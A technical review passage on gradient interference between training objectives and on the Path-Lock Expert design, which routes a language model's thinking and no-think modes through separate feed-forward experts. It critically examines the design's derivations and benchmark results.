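Serious conflict seems to be rare during pretraining. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text, and compared the sources' gradients throughout training. Cosines between languages seldom fell below $-0.1$, and those between the English sources were mostly positive. When two tasks are equally common, a cosine of $-0.1$ raises one task's loss only if the other task's gradient is more than ten times as large. PCGrad therefore had little conflict to remove and performed about the same as plain mixing.

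Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, studied models fine-tuned to alternate between reasoning and calling a search tool. In Qwen2.5-3B, gradients from reasoning tokens and tool-call tokens were nearly perpendicular, while gradients from tokens of the same type were well aligned. Joint training was still harmful, although by the one-step criterion it should not have been.

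The team froze the original model and gave each skill its own adapter, a small set of trainable matrices whose output is added to that of the frozen weights. A fixed rule based on special tokens chose the adapter. These are the average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks, where 1 would mean that every answer exactly matched the reference:

| Training | Starting from the Instruct model | Starting from the base model |
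|---|---|---|
| All weights shared | 0.336 | 0.303 |
| Several adapters with a learned router | 0.362 | 0.325 |
| One adapter per skill, chosen by rule | 0.399 | 0.405 |

A single adapter with the same total rank (roughly, the same number of trainable parameters) did about as well as sharing all the weights, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain. Two entirely separate models did about as well as the two adapters. These results are good evidence that separation helped, but the paper's explanation is weaker. According to the paper, averaging perpendicular gradients gives a compromise direction that suits neither skill. But in a plain gradient step, each loss would fall just as much as if the other gradient were absent. The argument works better if the training software fixes the length of each step, because two equal, perpendicular gradients then share that length and each loss falls by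 about 71% of what it would alone. That would slow training but wouldn't obviously make the final model worse. Occasional conflicts between the gradients, or curvature that a first-order formula ignores, might account for the rest of the gain.

In *MCPDisCo*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) found occasional conflicts between reasoning and tool use in Qwen3-4B. The gradients for the two skills stayed close to perpendicular and sometimes opposed each other. Adding gradient surgery raised the tasks solved from 21 to 25 out of 95, but each result comes from a single training run, and a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. Du and colleagues also caution that opposing gradients do not by themselves prove that one skill gets worse as the other improves.

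A cosine near zero may mean that the behaviours are compatible, that training is still far from the compromise point, or that noise from small batches is obscuring a real conflict. A single cosine also sums over all the weights, so it can hide conflicts in individual weights. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports that, in training on different wordings of the same task, the overall cosines were consistently positive although many individual weights received gradients of opposite sign. None of these experiments compared thinking and no-think gradients.

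### When one behaviour helps another

Shared weights also allow positive transfer, in which training on one task improves another. The order of training can decide whether this happens. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on worked examples from one subject at a time. Accuracy on the other subjects fell by 5.1 percentage points on average, and training on science alone cut logic from 31% to 10%. When they mixed the data for all four subjects, every score rose:

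| Training on worked examples | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| One subject after another | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% |
| All subjects mixed | 84.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% | 16.0% |

Most of the damage in this experiment therefore came from forgetting. Later training overwrote what the model had learned before, without the earlier examples to counteract the changes. Joint training includes those examples in every phase, so a drop after sequential training is poor evidence that two behaviours cannot share weights.

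Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning avoided the damage. It changed the weights far less than fine-tuning on examples did, and its changes for different subjects were almost perpendicular. But *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning did cause damage in Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on maths after science lowered science accuracy from 38.3% to 25.4%, while training on maths first raised the final science score to 40.8%. So nearly perpendicular updates in one model don't guarantee that reinforcement learning will avoid damage in another.

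Yang and colleagues' model scored 95.4% on logic after mixed training on maths, science and logic, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone. Some of this apparent positive transfer may come from differences in evaluation, because the logic-only model reached 97.7% on a logic test in their training records. Maths accuracy was about two points lower with mixed training than with maths alone.

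Thinking and no-think modes might also help each other. *TACLer* (2026), which introduces a training method for efficient reasoning, argues that a model trained only to answer directly may lengthen its answers to make up for the missing reasoning, and that training both modes together lets a model compress better reasoning into shorter answers. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* found the opposite. The difference in training may explain this, since *TACLer* uses reinforcement learning in three stages rather than ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture.

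The most thorough measurements come from languages. Adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at each one, an effect called the curse of multilinguality. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) measured this effect in 774 training experiments. For pairs of languages, it compared how many tokens a model trained half on each language and a model trained on only one of them needed to reach the same loss. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, while Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost uncorrelated with how much the other helped it.

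For larger numbers of languages, they fitted the formula

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of data per language, and the other symbols are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is an exponent, not a set of weights). The positive exponent of $K$ reflects competition for the model's capacity. The negative one reflects positive transfer, since each language needs slightly less data of its own. By this formula, a developer who quadruples the number of languages can keep the loss on each one unchanged with 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data, which is 32% less data per language. Interference and transfer happen in the same model at once, and separate experts give up some of the second to avoid the first.

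### Interference and superposition

Superposition is a different kind of overlap, in which a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. In Qwen3-4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so reading off one feature picks up roughly 2% of another that is active at the same time. This happens whenever the model runs, even without further training, whereas interference between behaviours happens during training and doesn't require them to be active together.

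Superposition can fit many features into the same space. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, under its definition of an ideal multilingual representation, the required capacity grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. In practice, models still get worse as languages are added, by an amount that depends on the data, computation and evaluation method. A shortage of directions therefore doesn't fully explain the decline. Separate feed-forward experts leave superposition in the residual stream largely unchanged, because all the experts read from and write to that stream.

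## Path-Lock Expert: how it is built and trained

Path-Lock Expert stops the thinking and no-think modes from training the same feed-forward weights, and leaves the rest of the model shared. Wang and colleagues start from a trained dense model, copy each feed-forward layer, and assign one copy to each mode. Only the feed-forward step of each block changes, to

$$x' = a + \mathrm{FFN}_r(\mathrm{Norm}(a)),$$

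where $a$ is again the token's vector after attention, $r = 0$ selects the no-think expert and $r = 1$ the thinking expert.

The value of $r$ is the same in all blocks and for every token of the prompt and the response. This lock leaves two possible paths through the model, whereas choosing $r$ separately in each of Qwen3-4B's 36 blocks would allow $2^{36}$.

### From the flag to the expert

Chat software puts markers between messages to show who is speaking, and the last marker in the model's input opens the assistant's turn. The routing code searches only the text before that marker and takes the last control token it finds there.

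Wang and colleagues trace this on a question about leap years that ends with the thinking flag:

1. The code finds the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
2. It searches everything to the left and finds the thinking flag as the last control token.
3. It sets $r = 1$ and passes this value to every block.
4. The model reads the prompt through the thinking experts, stores $r$, and reuses it for each token it generates.

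The response has a filled reasoning block followed by a full answer. If the no-think flag were in the same place, the code would set $r = 0$ and every transformer block would run its other expert.

If a prompt contains several flags, the last one applies, so a user can change modes during a conversation and a system template can override the user. If it contains none, the code raises an error during training and strict evaluation, and otherwise picks the no-think expert. A flag that the model writes in its response has no effect, because the response comes after the marker.

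Earlier responses in a conversation do come before the last marker, though, so by the paper's description, a flag in the model's previous answer would set the mode for the next answer if the user's new message contained no flag. A user who asks what a flag means could also switch modes by accident.

Wang and colleagues register each flag as a single token. Some tokenizers can't do this and break the flags into pieces that also occur in ordinary words. In that case the code turns the tokens back into text and looks for the complete flag. It chose correctly on all 37,500 training examples in their test, and flags inserted to mislead it never did. (The paper calls these examples the full training set, but gives the size of its main corpus as 54,000.)

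### Data and batches

Half of the main corpus consists of long reasoned answers from the existing Superior-Reasoning dataset. For the other half, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, answered problems from the same dataset in its no-think mode. Wang and colleagues kept an answer only if it was correct, stayed within a length limit for its subject, and contained no reflective words. They then trained the model on the responses with the usual next-token prediction loss. The paper gives neither the optimiser nor the learning rate, so anyone rebuilding the model would have to look for them in the published code.

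The code holds one value of $r$ at a time, so every example in a batch must have the same mode. This keeps the code simple, but a server running it would also have to group requests by mode.

Let $\alpha$ stand for the shared weights, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ for those of the no-think and thinking experts. Over the whole corpus, training minimises

$$L = \pi_0 L_0(\alpha, \beta_0) + \pi_1 L_1(\alpha, \beta_1),$$

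with $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ again the two modes' shares of the examples. The gradients are

$$\nabla_{\beta_0} L = \pi_0 \nabla_{\beta_0} L_0, \qquad \nabla_{\beta_1} L = \pi_1 \nabla_{\beta_1} L_1, \qquad \nabla_{\alpha} L = \pi_0 \nabla_{\alpha} L_0 + \pi_1 \nabla_{\alpha} L_1.$$

The no-think experts don't run on a thinking batch, so their gradient is exactly zero, as with any unused expert. This separation also depends on choosing the expert once per sequence, because a single response could update both experts if the model chose one for each token.

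### How the copies drift apart

Before fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues checked that the expanded Qwen3 model still behaved like the original. It produced identical tokens for all 12 combinations of prompt and mode that they tried, and all 108 weight matrices they compared (three in each of 36 blocks) were equal. Random starting weights therefore can't explain any later difference between the experts.

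Suppose that training uses plain gradient descent, and that each mode has had $T$ batches. The experts then differ by

$$\beta_1^{(T)} - \beta_0^{(T)} = -\eta \sum_{s=0}^{T-1}\left(g_1^{(s)} - g_0^{(s)}\right),$$

where $g_r^{(s)}$ is the gradient of expert $r$ on its batch number $s$. Anything the two gradients have in common cancels. If both kinds of answer teach the same notation, for example, both experts learn it and it does not separate them.

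The distance between the experts is poor evidence that they have specialised. Two experts trained on random halves of the same data would also drift apart, because the gradient varies from batch to batch.

### What the shared weights still couple

The matrix of second derivatives shows how moving one weight changes the gradient of another. With rows and columns in the order $\alpha$, $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$, it is

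$$\nabla^2 L = \begin{pmatrix} \pi_0 H^{(0)}_{\alpha\alpha} + \pi_1 H^{(1)}_{\alpha\alpha} & \pi_0 H^{(0)}_{\alpha\beta_0} & \pi_1 H^{(1)}_{\alpha\beta_1} \\ \pi_0 H^{(0)}_{\beta_0\alpha} & \pi_0 H^{(0)}_{\beta_0\beta_0} & 0 \\ \pi_1 H^{(1)}_{\beta_1\alpha} & 0 & \pi_1 H^{(1)}_{\beta_1\beta_1} \end{pmatrix},$$

where $H^{(r)}_{ab}$ contains the second derivatives of $L_r$ with respect to $a$ and $b$. The two zeros mean that moving one expert leaves the other's gradient unchanged, as long as $\alpha$ stays fixed. Wang and colleagues call this partial block-diagonalisation. It is only partial because the first row and column connect both experts to the shared weights.

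Training one mode can still disturb the other through the weights they share. Consider a model with one shared weight, $\alpha$, and two expert weights, $\beta_0$ for no-think and $\beta_1$ for thinking. Let the losses be $L_0 = \tfrac12(\alpha+\beta_0)^2$ and $L_1 = \tfrac12(\alpha+\beta_1-2)^2$, and start all three weights at 0, where direct answering is already perfect. A thinking batch with step size 0.1 moves $\alpha$ and $\beta_1$ to 0.2. Although $\beta_0$ hasn't changed, $L_0$ has risen from 0 to 0.02 and its gradient with respect to $\beta_0$ from 0 to 0.2. Later no-think batches can repair this by lowering $\beta_0$. In a real model, the no-think expert can repair the damage only as far as its own weights can compensate for the changes in attention.

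### Momentum, weight decay and cached states

Wang and colleagues warn that their drift formula is exact only for plain gradient descent. Most language-model training uses optimisers with a memory, and by deduction these can move an expert whose gradient is zero. With momentum, the update is

$$v \leftarrow \mu v + g, \qquad \beta_r \leftarrow \beta_r - \eta v.$$

When $g$ is zero, $v$ shrinks but does not become zero. At the common setting $\mu = 0.9$, a single gradient eventually moves the weights by $\eta g(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 10\eta g$. Nine tenths of that movement happens in later steps, some of them on the other mode's batches. This is mostly harmless, because the later movement still follows the expert's own past gradients.

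Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would affect an expert even if its mode never came up. With a step size of $10^{-5}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, an idle expert's weights would shrink by about 1% in 10,000 steps. Leaving the idle expert out of the optimiser step avoids both effects. PyTorch's standard optimisers automatically skip a weight that has no gradient at all, but not one whose gradient is zero.

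It also follows from this design that when a user changes modes during a conversation, the safe option is to reread the whole conversation through the new mode's experts. A model normally avoids rereading the text for every new token by caching keys and values, the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens. In the first block, these are the same in both modes. From the second block on, they depend on what the previous experts added to the residual stream, so a cache from the thinking mode doesn't fit the no-think mode, although the two share all their attention weights.

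In *MixReasoning*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in a model that switches an adapter on and off within a response. They keep a cache for each mode and, at a switch, process only the tokens written since that mode last ran. Because a model can process many tokens in parallel, they estimate that a switch takes about as long as generating one or two tokens. Path-Lock Expert could do the same if it had memory for two caches.

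Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, avoid rereading the prompt. Their model reads it with the adapter off in both modes and turns the adapter on only for responses in reasoning mode. They trained the adapter the same way and saw no drop in reasoning accuracy. A Path-Lock model could similarly read every prompt through one fixed set of experts, though Wang and colleagues did not try this. This would not eliminate rereading in a long conversation, because the base model still has to reread whatever an adapter has written, as *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) points out.

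### The case for copying the feed-forward layers

Wang and colleagues argue that the modes can share their understanding of a text and need separate weights only for turning it into a response. Let $u$ be the vector that reaches a feed-forward layer, and $J$ the sensitivity of the next-token scores to a small change in the residual stream. The difference between the two modes' scores is then roughly

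$$o_1 - o_0 \approx J(u)\,\big(\mathrm{FFN}_1(u) - \mathrm{FFN}_0(u)\big).$$

The approximation is accurate only when the layer's output is small, and it assumes $u$ is the same in both modes, which is generally untrue after the first block. A more serious problem is that the same formula applies to any layer that adds its output to the residual stream, including attention. The formula therefore shows that separate feed-forward layers can produce different responses, but gives no reason to prefer them to separate attention layers.

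For that, the paper relies on earlier work about what feed-forward layers do. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), by Geva, Schuster and colleagues, treats the layer as a store of patterns. In the notation of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and leaving out constant terms, the older ungated layer computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x W_K)_i\, v_i.$$

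Column $i$ of $W_K$ is a key that detects a pattern in the input, $\phi$ turns the match into a strength, and $v_i$ is the value vector that the layer adds in response. In the gated layers of Qwen3, two matrices set the strength together, but the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors. Geva and colleagues found that value vectors in the upper layers tend to favour the tokens that usually follow the patterns their keys detect. Each layer combines hundreds of active key-value pairs, and the model builds up its prediction from layer to layer. A 2022 paper by Geva and others describes this process as promoting concepts in the vocabulary.

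This makes feed-forward layers a plausible place to control whether the next word is "Wait" or the answer. But both papers are about prediction in general, and neither compares a reasoning mode with a direct one.

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence. They took two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and replaced all their feed-forward weights with those of the base models they came from. The hybrids kept the reasoning models' attention weights but showed little sign of reasoning. The 7B hybrid's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the base model. Fine-tuning only the hybrid's feed-forward layers reduced its disagreement with the reasoning model to 8.5%.

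They also trained small add-ons to imitate what fine-tuning had changed in the 7B model's feed-forward layers. About 2.5% of the features in these add-ons were responsible for words like "wait". Removing those features more than halved the length of responses without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The behaviour measured by counting reflective words can therefore depend on a small part of the feed-forward computation.

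Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples with adapters on both attention and feed-forward matrices. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, yet achieved 73–90% of the improvement from training all the weights. The model got worse without the attention adapters but still beat the original. Without the feed-forward adapters, it did poorly on all three benchmarks and fell below the original on one.

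### The case for attention

In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) instead locate reasoning mainly in the output projection, the last matrix of each attention layer, which writes the layer's result into the residual stream. In the larger models they examined, reasoning training changed the output projections more than any other type of matrix. When they moved only the output projections of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model into its base model, accuracy on AIME24 rose from 6.7% to 20%, close to the reasoning model's 23.3%. When they moved the feed-forward layers instead, the resulting model produced gibberish.

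With 30 problems, that improvement amounts to four more correct answers, and it disappeared at 7 billion parameters, although the responses still became longer. Swapping weights between models also tests whether the parts fit together, as well as where a behaviour lies. Shao and Wu therefore trained selected parts of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples and kept the rest frozen:

| Parts trained (normalisation always included) | Parameters trained | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA |
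|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Embedding and output head | 1.5 billion | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| These and output projections | 3.2 billion | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| These and all other attention matrices | 5.6 billion | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| Everything | 32.8 billion | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

Training the output projections alone produced most of the gain in mathematics, but only about a third of the gain on GPQA. The experiment has no version that trains the feed-forward layers and freezes attention, so it cannot show that training the output projections works better than training the feed-forward layers.

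In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), removing weak components from the query and key matrices of attention in Llama 3.1 8B caused an average loss of 19.5 across five reasoning tasks, compared with 15.3 for the feed-forward matrices and 27.4 for attention and feed-forward matrices together. The amounts removed differed between matrix types, so the ranking means little, but reasoning needs both attention and feed-forward layers.

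Some of the disagreement comes from confusing where training changes a model with where the change takes effect. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026), the adapters sat only on attention matrices, yet 58.4% of the measured effect passed through the feed-forward layers. The reverse can also happen, because a changed feed-forward layer alters the input to every later attention layer. Together, the experiments suggest that developers can train much of a reasoning style into either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers. The case for feed-forward experts is therefore reasonable but not decisive. Wang and colleagues suspect that some remaining leakage comes from the shared attention layers, but they did not train a version with separate attention weights.

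Shao and Wu propose an alternative with separate output projections for reasoning and conversation, but they have not built it. In Qwen3-4B, a second set of projections would add about 0.38 billion parameters, one seventh of what the second feed-forward expert adds. Their design would also duplicate the embedding, normalisation and output head, so the saving would be smaller than that comparison suggests.

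### Switching adapters instead of experts

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is cheaper still. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices,

$$W' = W + sBA,$$

where $s$ sets the adapter's strength and the rank is the inner dimension of $BA$. At rank 128, adapters on all of Qwen3-4B's feed-forward matrices would have 0.17 billion parameters, about 6% of a second expert. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a small addition may be unable to separate two competing styles fully, but did not test it.

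Bondarenko and colleagues, who work at Qualcomm, wanted a reasoning mode that fits on a phone. They trained adapters of rank 128 on reasoned answers and compared them with training all the weights:

| Model and benchmark | Original | Adapter | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME24 | 10% | 56% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 76% | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, AIME24 | 9% | 18% | 51% |
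| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 66% | 79% | 92% |

The adapter came close in the larger model and fell far short in the smaller one. This supports the worry about capacity, although Bondarenko and colleagues note that the training settings may also be a cause. With the adapter off, their model is exactly the original, so reasoning training cannot affect its direct answers. Path-Lock Expert lacks this advantage because training in either mode changes its attention layers.

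Lu and colleagues did the opposite and gave reasoning models an adapter for concise answers. At full strength on Qwen3-8B, it cut the average response on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, from 2,403 tokens to 534, while accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 92.9%. On AIME24, accuracy dropped from 64.7% to 30%, and responses still averaged 6,021 tokens, more than the 4,062 that *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* measured for the model's built-in no-think mode. The adapter therefore did not make the model answer hard problems directly.

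However, the strength $s$ is adjustable. At half strength, the same model scored 52.1% on AIME24 with 9,285 tokens, between its two extremes. An adapter can therefore offer something like medium effort, which a rule that picks one of two experts cannot.

An adapter's position also matters. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) tested this on ordinary question-answering tasks. Qwen2.5-3B scored 44.9% on a set of easy science questions with only its query, key and value matrices adapted, against 93.7% with all the chosen matrices adapted. Adapting only the feed-forward matrices came within one point of adapting the full set on average. The attention-only version left out the output projection, so it doesn't test Shao and Wu's hypothesis.

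A small extra feed-forward layer that runs alongside the frozen one is a middle option between a low-rank adapter and a full expert. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that such layers kept a behaviour in one place better than low-rank adapters did. It attributes this to the fact that two low-rank adapters on the same matrix both add to a single weight update, which tends to make them alike when the same examples train both. But if a flag turns on only one adapter at a time, no example trains both, so low-rank adapters may separate the modes better than this result suggests. In the tool-use experiments by Li and colleagues, two adapters chosen by rule did about as well as two complete models. Wang and colleagues did not run mode-specific adapters as a baseline, so their experiments don't show whether Path-Lock Expert needs a full second set of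 feed-forward weights.

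## Path-Lock Expert: what the experiments found

On Qwen3-4B, separate experts made no-think answers much shorter and far less full of reflective words than those of a dense model trained on the same examples. Accuracy improved on only one of four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also report gains for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but some of those comparisons seem to involve different training data or test questions.

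### The comparison

The training corpus has 54,000 examples, 27,000 for each mode. The main experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The dense baseline applies the two-phase recipe from *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* to the same starting models. The benchmarks are AIME24, MATH500, MMLU-STEM and GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct is an odd starting point for a study of direct answering, because it writes long answers even though the Qwen team released it as a model without a thinking mode. On AIME24 it averages 9,932 tokens and about two reflective words per answer, and it gets 63.3% of the problems right. When Wang and colleagues added a no-think flag to the prompt, it still averaged 7,950 tokens. Getting short answers to hard problems from this model therefore requires training.

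### Qwen3-4B in no-think mode

| Benchmark | Accuracy: dense | Accuracy: Path-Lock | Tokens: dense | Tokens: Path-Lock | Reflective words per answer: dense | Reflective words per answer: Path-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 35.33% | 44.67% | 8,665 | 4,101 | 6.01 | 0.35 |
| MATH500 | 83.28% | 82.36% | 1,040 | 702 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.96% | 45.86% | 2,514 | 736 | 5.34 | 0.23 |
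| MMLU-STEM | 86.71% | 86.61% | 264 | 180 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Wang and colleagues put most weight on AIME24, where a gain of 9.3 points amounts to 2.8 of the 30 problems. The percentages are consistent with five answers per problem, with 67 of 150 correct for Path-Lock Expert and 53 for the dense model. If the answers were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 5.6 points, and two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. This is only a rough guide, because each problem has five answers and both models answer the same problems. It also doesn't account for randomness in training, which could make a second run on the same data produce a somewhat better or worse model.

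On the other three benchmarks the dense model is ahead by less than a point. Answer length falls much more consistently, by about a third on MATH500 and MMLU-STEM, half on AIME24 and 71% on GPQA. For this model, then, there is good evidence of shorter answers but only weak evidence of better accuracy.

On AIME24, Path-Lock Expert got more problems right than the dense model with half the tokens, so extra length can't explain its higher accuracy. In the dense hybrids, by contrast, no-think accuracy tended to rise when the answers got longer, and much of the gain came from leaked reasoning. However, the averages can't rule out that some of the dense model's answers got stuck in a loop and ran on until they hit the token limit. Those answers would be long, wrong and possibly full of "wait", so even a few would worsen all three measures. Medians, or the share of unfinished answers, would help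 to settle this.

An average of 4,101 tokens is several pages of working, not a direct answer in the ordinary sense. The direct answers in the training data have no reflective words, so the no-think expert learned to write out its working without them. The dense model trained on the same filtered answers but still produced 17 times as many reflective words in total, or eight times as many per token.

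In thinking mode, the two models scored 61.33% and 60.00% on AIME24, a difference of less than half a problem. Separating the experts did no visible harm there, though neither model beat the 63.3% that Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored before this training. Path-Lock's thinking mode did improve on that starting model in other subjects, scoring 49.5% against 42.3% on GPQA and 91.1% against 87.5% on MMLU-STEM. On GPQA, however, it used 15,014 tokens per answer, compared with 445 for the starting model.

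The main results also include Qwen3-4B as released, the hybrid version with both modes. In no-think mode, it used fewer reflective words than Path-Lock Expert on all four benchmarks (0.17 against 0.35 on AIME24, and 0.05 against 0.23 on GPQA), but its answers were two to four times as long. It therefore leaked less as measured by reflective words, but much more as measured by length. The two models have different starting points, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the experts, but it does show why counting reflective words alone is a poor measure of leakage.

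The dense baseline and Path-Lock Expert also differ in their training schedules. The baseline has two phases, whereas the paper describes a single round of fine-tuning for Path-Lock Expert. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, the extra phase lowered no-think accuracy on smaller datasets, by two to five points on AIME24. With 54,000 examples, a dense model trained on a plain mixture might therefore close part of the accuracy gap, though its answers would probably be even longer.

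### Two datasets in the Qwen2.5-7B results

The reported gains are larger for Qwen2.5-7B, with no-think scores of 26.00% against 3.33% on AIME24 and 83.20% against 63.56% on MATH500. According to the text, all these models trained on the 54,000-example corpus, which draws on Superior-Reasoning, but the tables suggest otherwise.

Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation (an experiment that changes one ingredient at a time) in which they trained Path-Lock Expert on OpenR1-Math, the dataset of their earlier paper. Here are the no-think results for Qwen2.5-7B from the main table beside those from the ablation, as accuracy and average tokens:

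| Benchmark | Dense baseline | Path-Lock, main table | Path-Lock, OpenR1-Math | Path-Lock, Superior-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 63.56%, 593 | 83.20%, 614 | 83.20%, 614 | 74.80%, 525 |
| AIME24 | 3.33%, 1,037 | 26.00%, 1,329 | 24.00%, 1,329 | 22.00%, 4,120 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30.00%, 2,910 | 30.00%, 3,857 | 40.00%, 871 | 30.00%, 3,857 |
| MMLU-STEM | 59.44%, 774 | 92.22%, 139 | 88.89%, 352 | 92.22%, 139 |

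No single model in the ablation produced the whole column in the main table. The MATH500 result and AIME24 length are those for OpenR1-Math, while the GPQA and MMLU-STEM results are those for Superior-Reasoning. The AIME24 accuracy of 26.00% matches neither dataset's result.

The dense baseline has a similar problem. Its MATH500 and MMLU-STEM scores match to the last digit those that *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports for a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on 140,000 examples from OpenR1-Math. So the claim that both architectures learned from identical data does not hold for this model, at least on those two benchmarks.

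The fairest comparison is probably between the dense baseline and the OpenR1-Math column, since both derive from the same source. In that comparison, Path-Lock Expert is more accurate on every benchmark, by 10 points on GPQA and at least 20 on the rest. The awkward result in the main table, where its GPQA answers were longer than the dense model's but no more accurate, also disappears. That result remains with Superior-Reasoning, where the GPQA answers contained no reflective words but were still five times as long as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 775 tokens.

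However, the Qwen2.5-7B results with OpenR1-Math look too good, and something other than separate experts is probably raising them. A Path-Lock model's no-think expert is trained only on direct answers, so it should score about the same as the earlier paper's no-think specialist, which was also trained on OpenR1-Math, allowing for their different starting models. But the Qwen2.5-7B model's no-think expert scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 24.0% on AIME24, while the specialist scored 53.1% and 2.3%. The hybrid version of Qwen3-4B scored only 51.6% and 16.0% in no-think mode after Path-Lock training on OpenR1-Math, though apparently with fewer examples.

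The main table also uses a low MATH500 score of 59.94% for the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The same model scored 75.4% in another evaluation, and using that score reduces Path-Lock Expert's improvement from 23 points to 8.

### How many questions the ablations used

Most of the accuracies in the ablation tables seem to come from subsets of the benchmarks. Nearly all the AIME24 and GPQA scores are multiples of 2 points, the MATH500 scores are multiples of 0.4 points, and nearly all the MMLU-STEM scores are multiples of one ninetieth. Results on the full benchmarks would not fall on those steps so regularly. This pattern would result if the models had given five answers each to 10 AIME24 problems, 10 GPQA questions, 50 MATH500 problems and 18 MMLU-STEM questions. The exceptions are the GPQA and MMLU-STEM scores of the model trained from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which also appear in the main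 table. That model's AIME24 score of 44.67% can't come from 50 answers either, so the Qwen3-4B comparison above seems to rest on the full tests.

If this reading is right, the 92.22% on MMLU-STEM for Qwen2.5-7B means 83 correct answers out of 90, and the 3,857 tokens on GPQA are an average over 50 answers to 10 questions. The dense model's scores aren't possible with these sample sizes, so it probably answered the full set. A gap between the two models' scores could then reflect the difficulty of the selected questions as well as the models' abilities. Ten questions are too few to tell whether GPQA accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

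The scores for Llama 3.1 8B fit the same steps. Wang and colleagues trained this model on 20,000 examples from OpenR1-Math and compared it with the two-phase recipe on the same amount of data. The dense scores again match the tables of *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, which also list a dense model trained on a plain mixture of 20,000 examples. That model makes a stronger baseline for no-think accuracy:

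| Benchmark, no-think mode | Llama Instruct | Dense, two phases | Dense, plain mixture | Path-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.3% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 56.0% |
| AIME24 | 6.0% | 4.3% | 5.7% | 12.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30.5% | 26.7% | 32.5% | 32.0% |
| MMLU-STEM | 53.0% | 53.4% | 59.9% | 76.7% |

Path-Lock Expert outperformed the two-phase baseline on most benchmarks, though the plain mixture matched it on GPQA. In thinking mode, Path-Lock Expert scored two points lower than the baseline on MATH500 but higher on the other three benchmarks, with the largest gain on AIME24 (18.0% against 7.0%).

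The Llama tables report accuracy but not output lengths or reflective words, so they can't show that the architecture achieved its purpose of reducing leakage. Those measurements would be useful for MMLU-STEM, where the no-think mode scores 76.7%, only two points below the thinking mode and 24 points above Llama Instruct. In the earlier paper, a dense Qwen2.5-7B model had a similarly strong no-think score on this benchmark because its "direct" answers were mostly reasoning.

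### General knowledge

The full MMLU benchmark has 14,042 questions across 57 subjects, including law and medicine. Path-Lock Expert, built on Qwen3-4B, scored 73.4% in no-think mode with 164 tokens per answer. Wang and colleagues compare this with 57.1% and 1,548 tokens for the dense recipe, an apparent 16-point gain.

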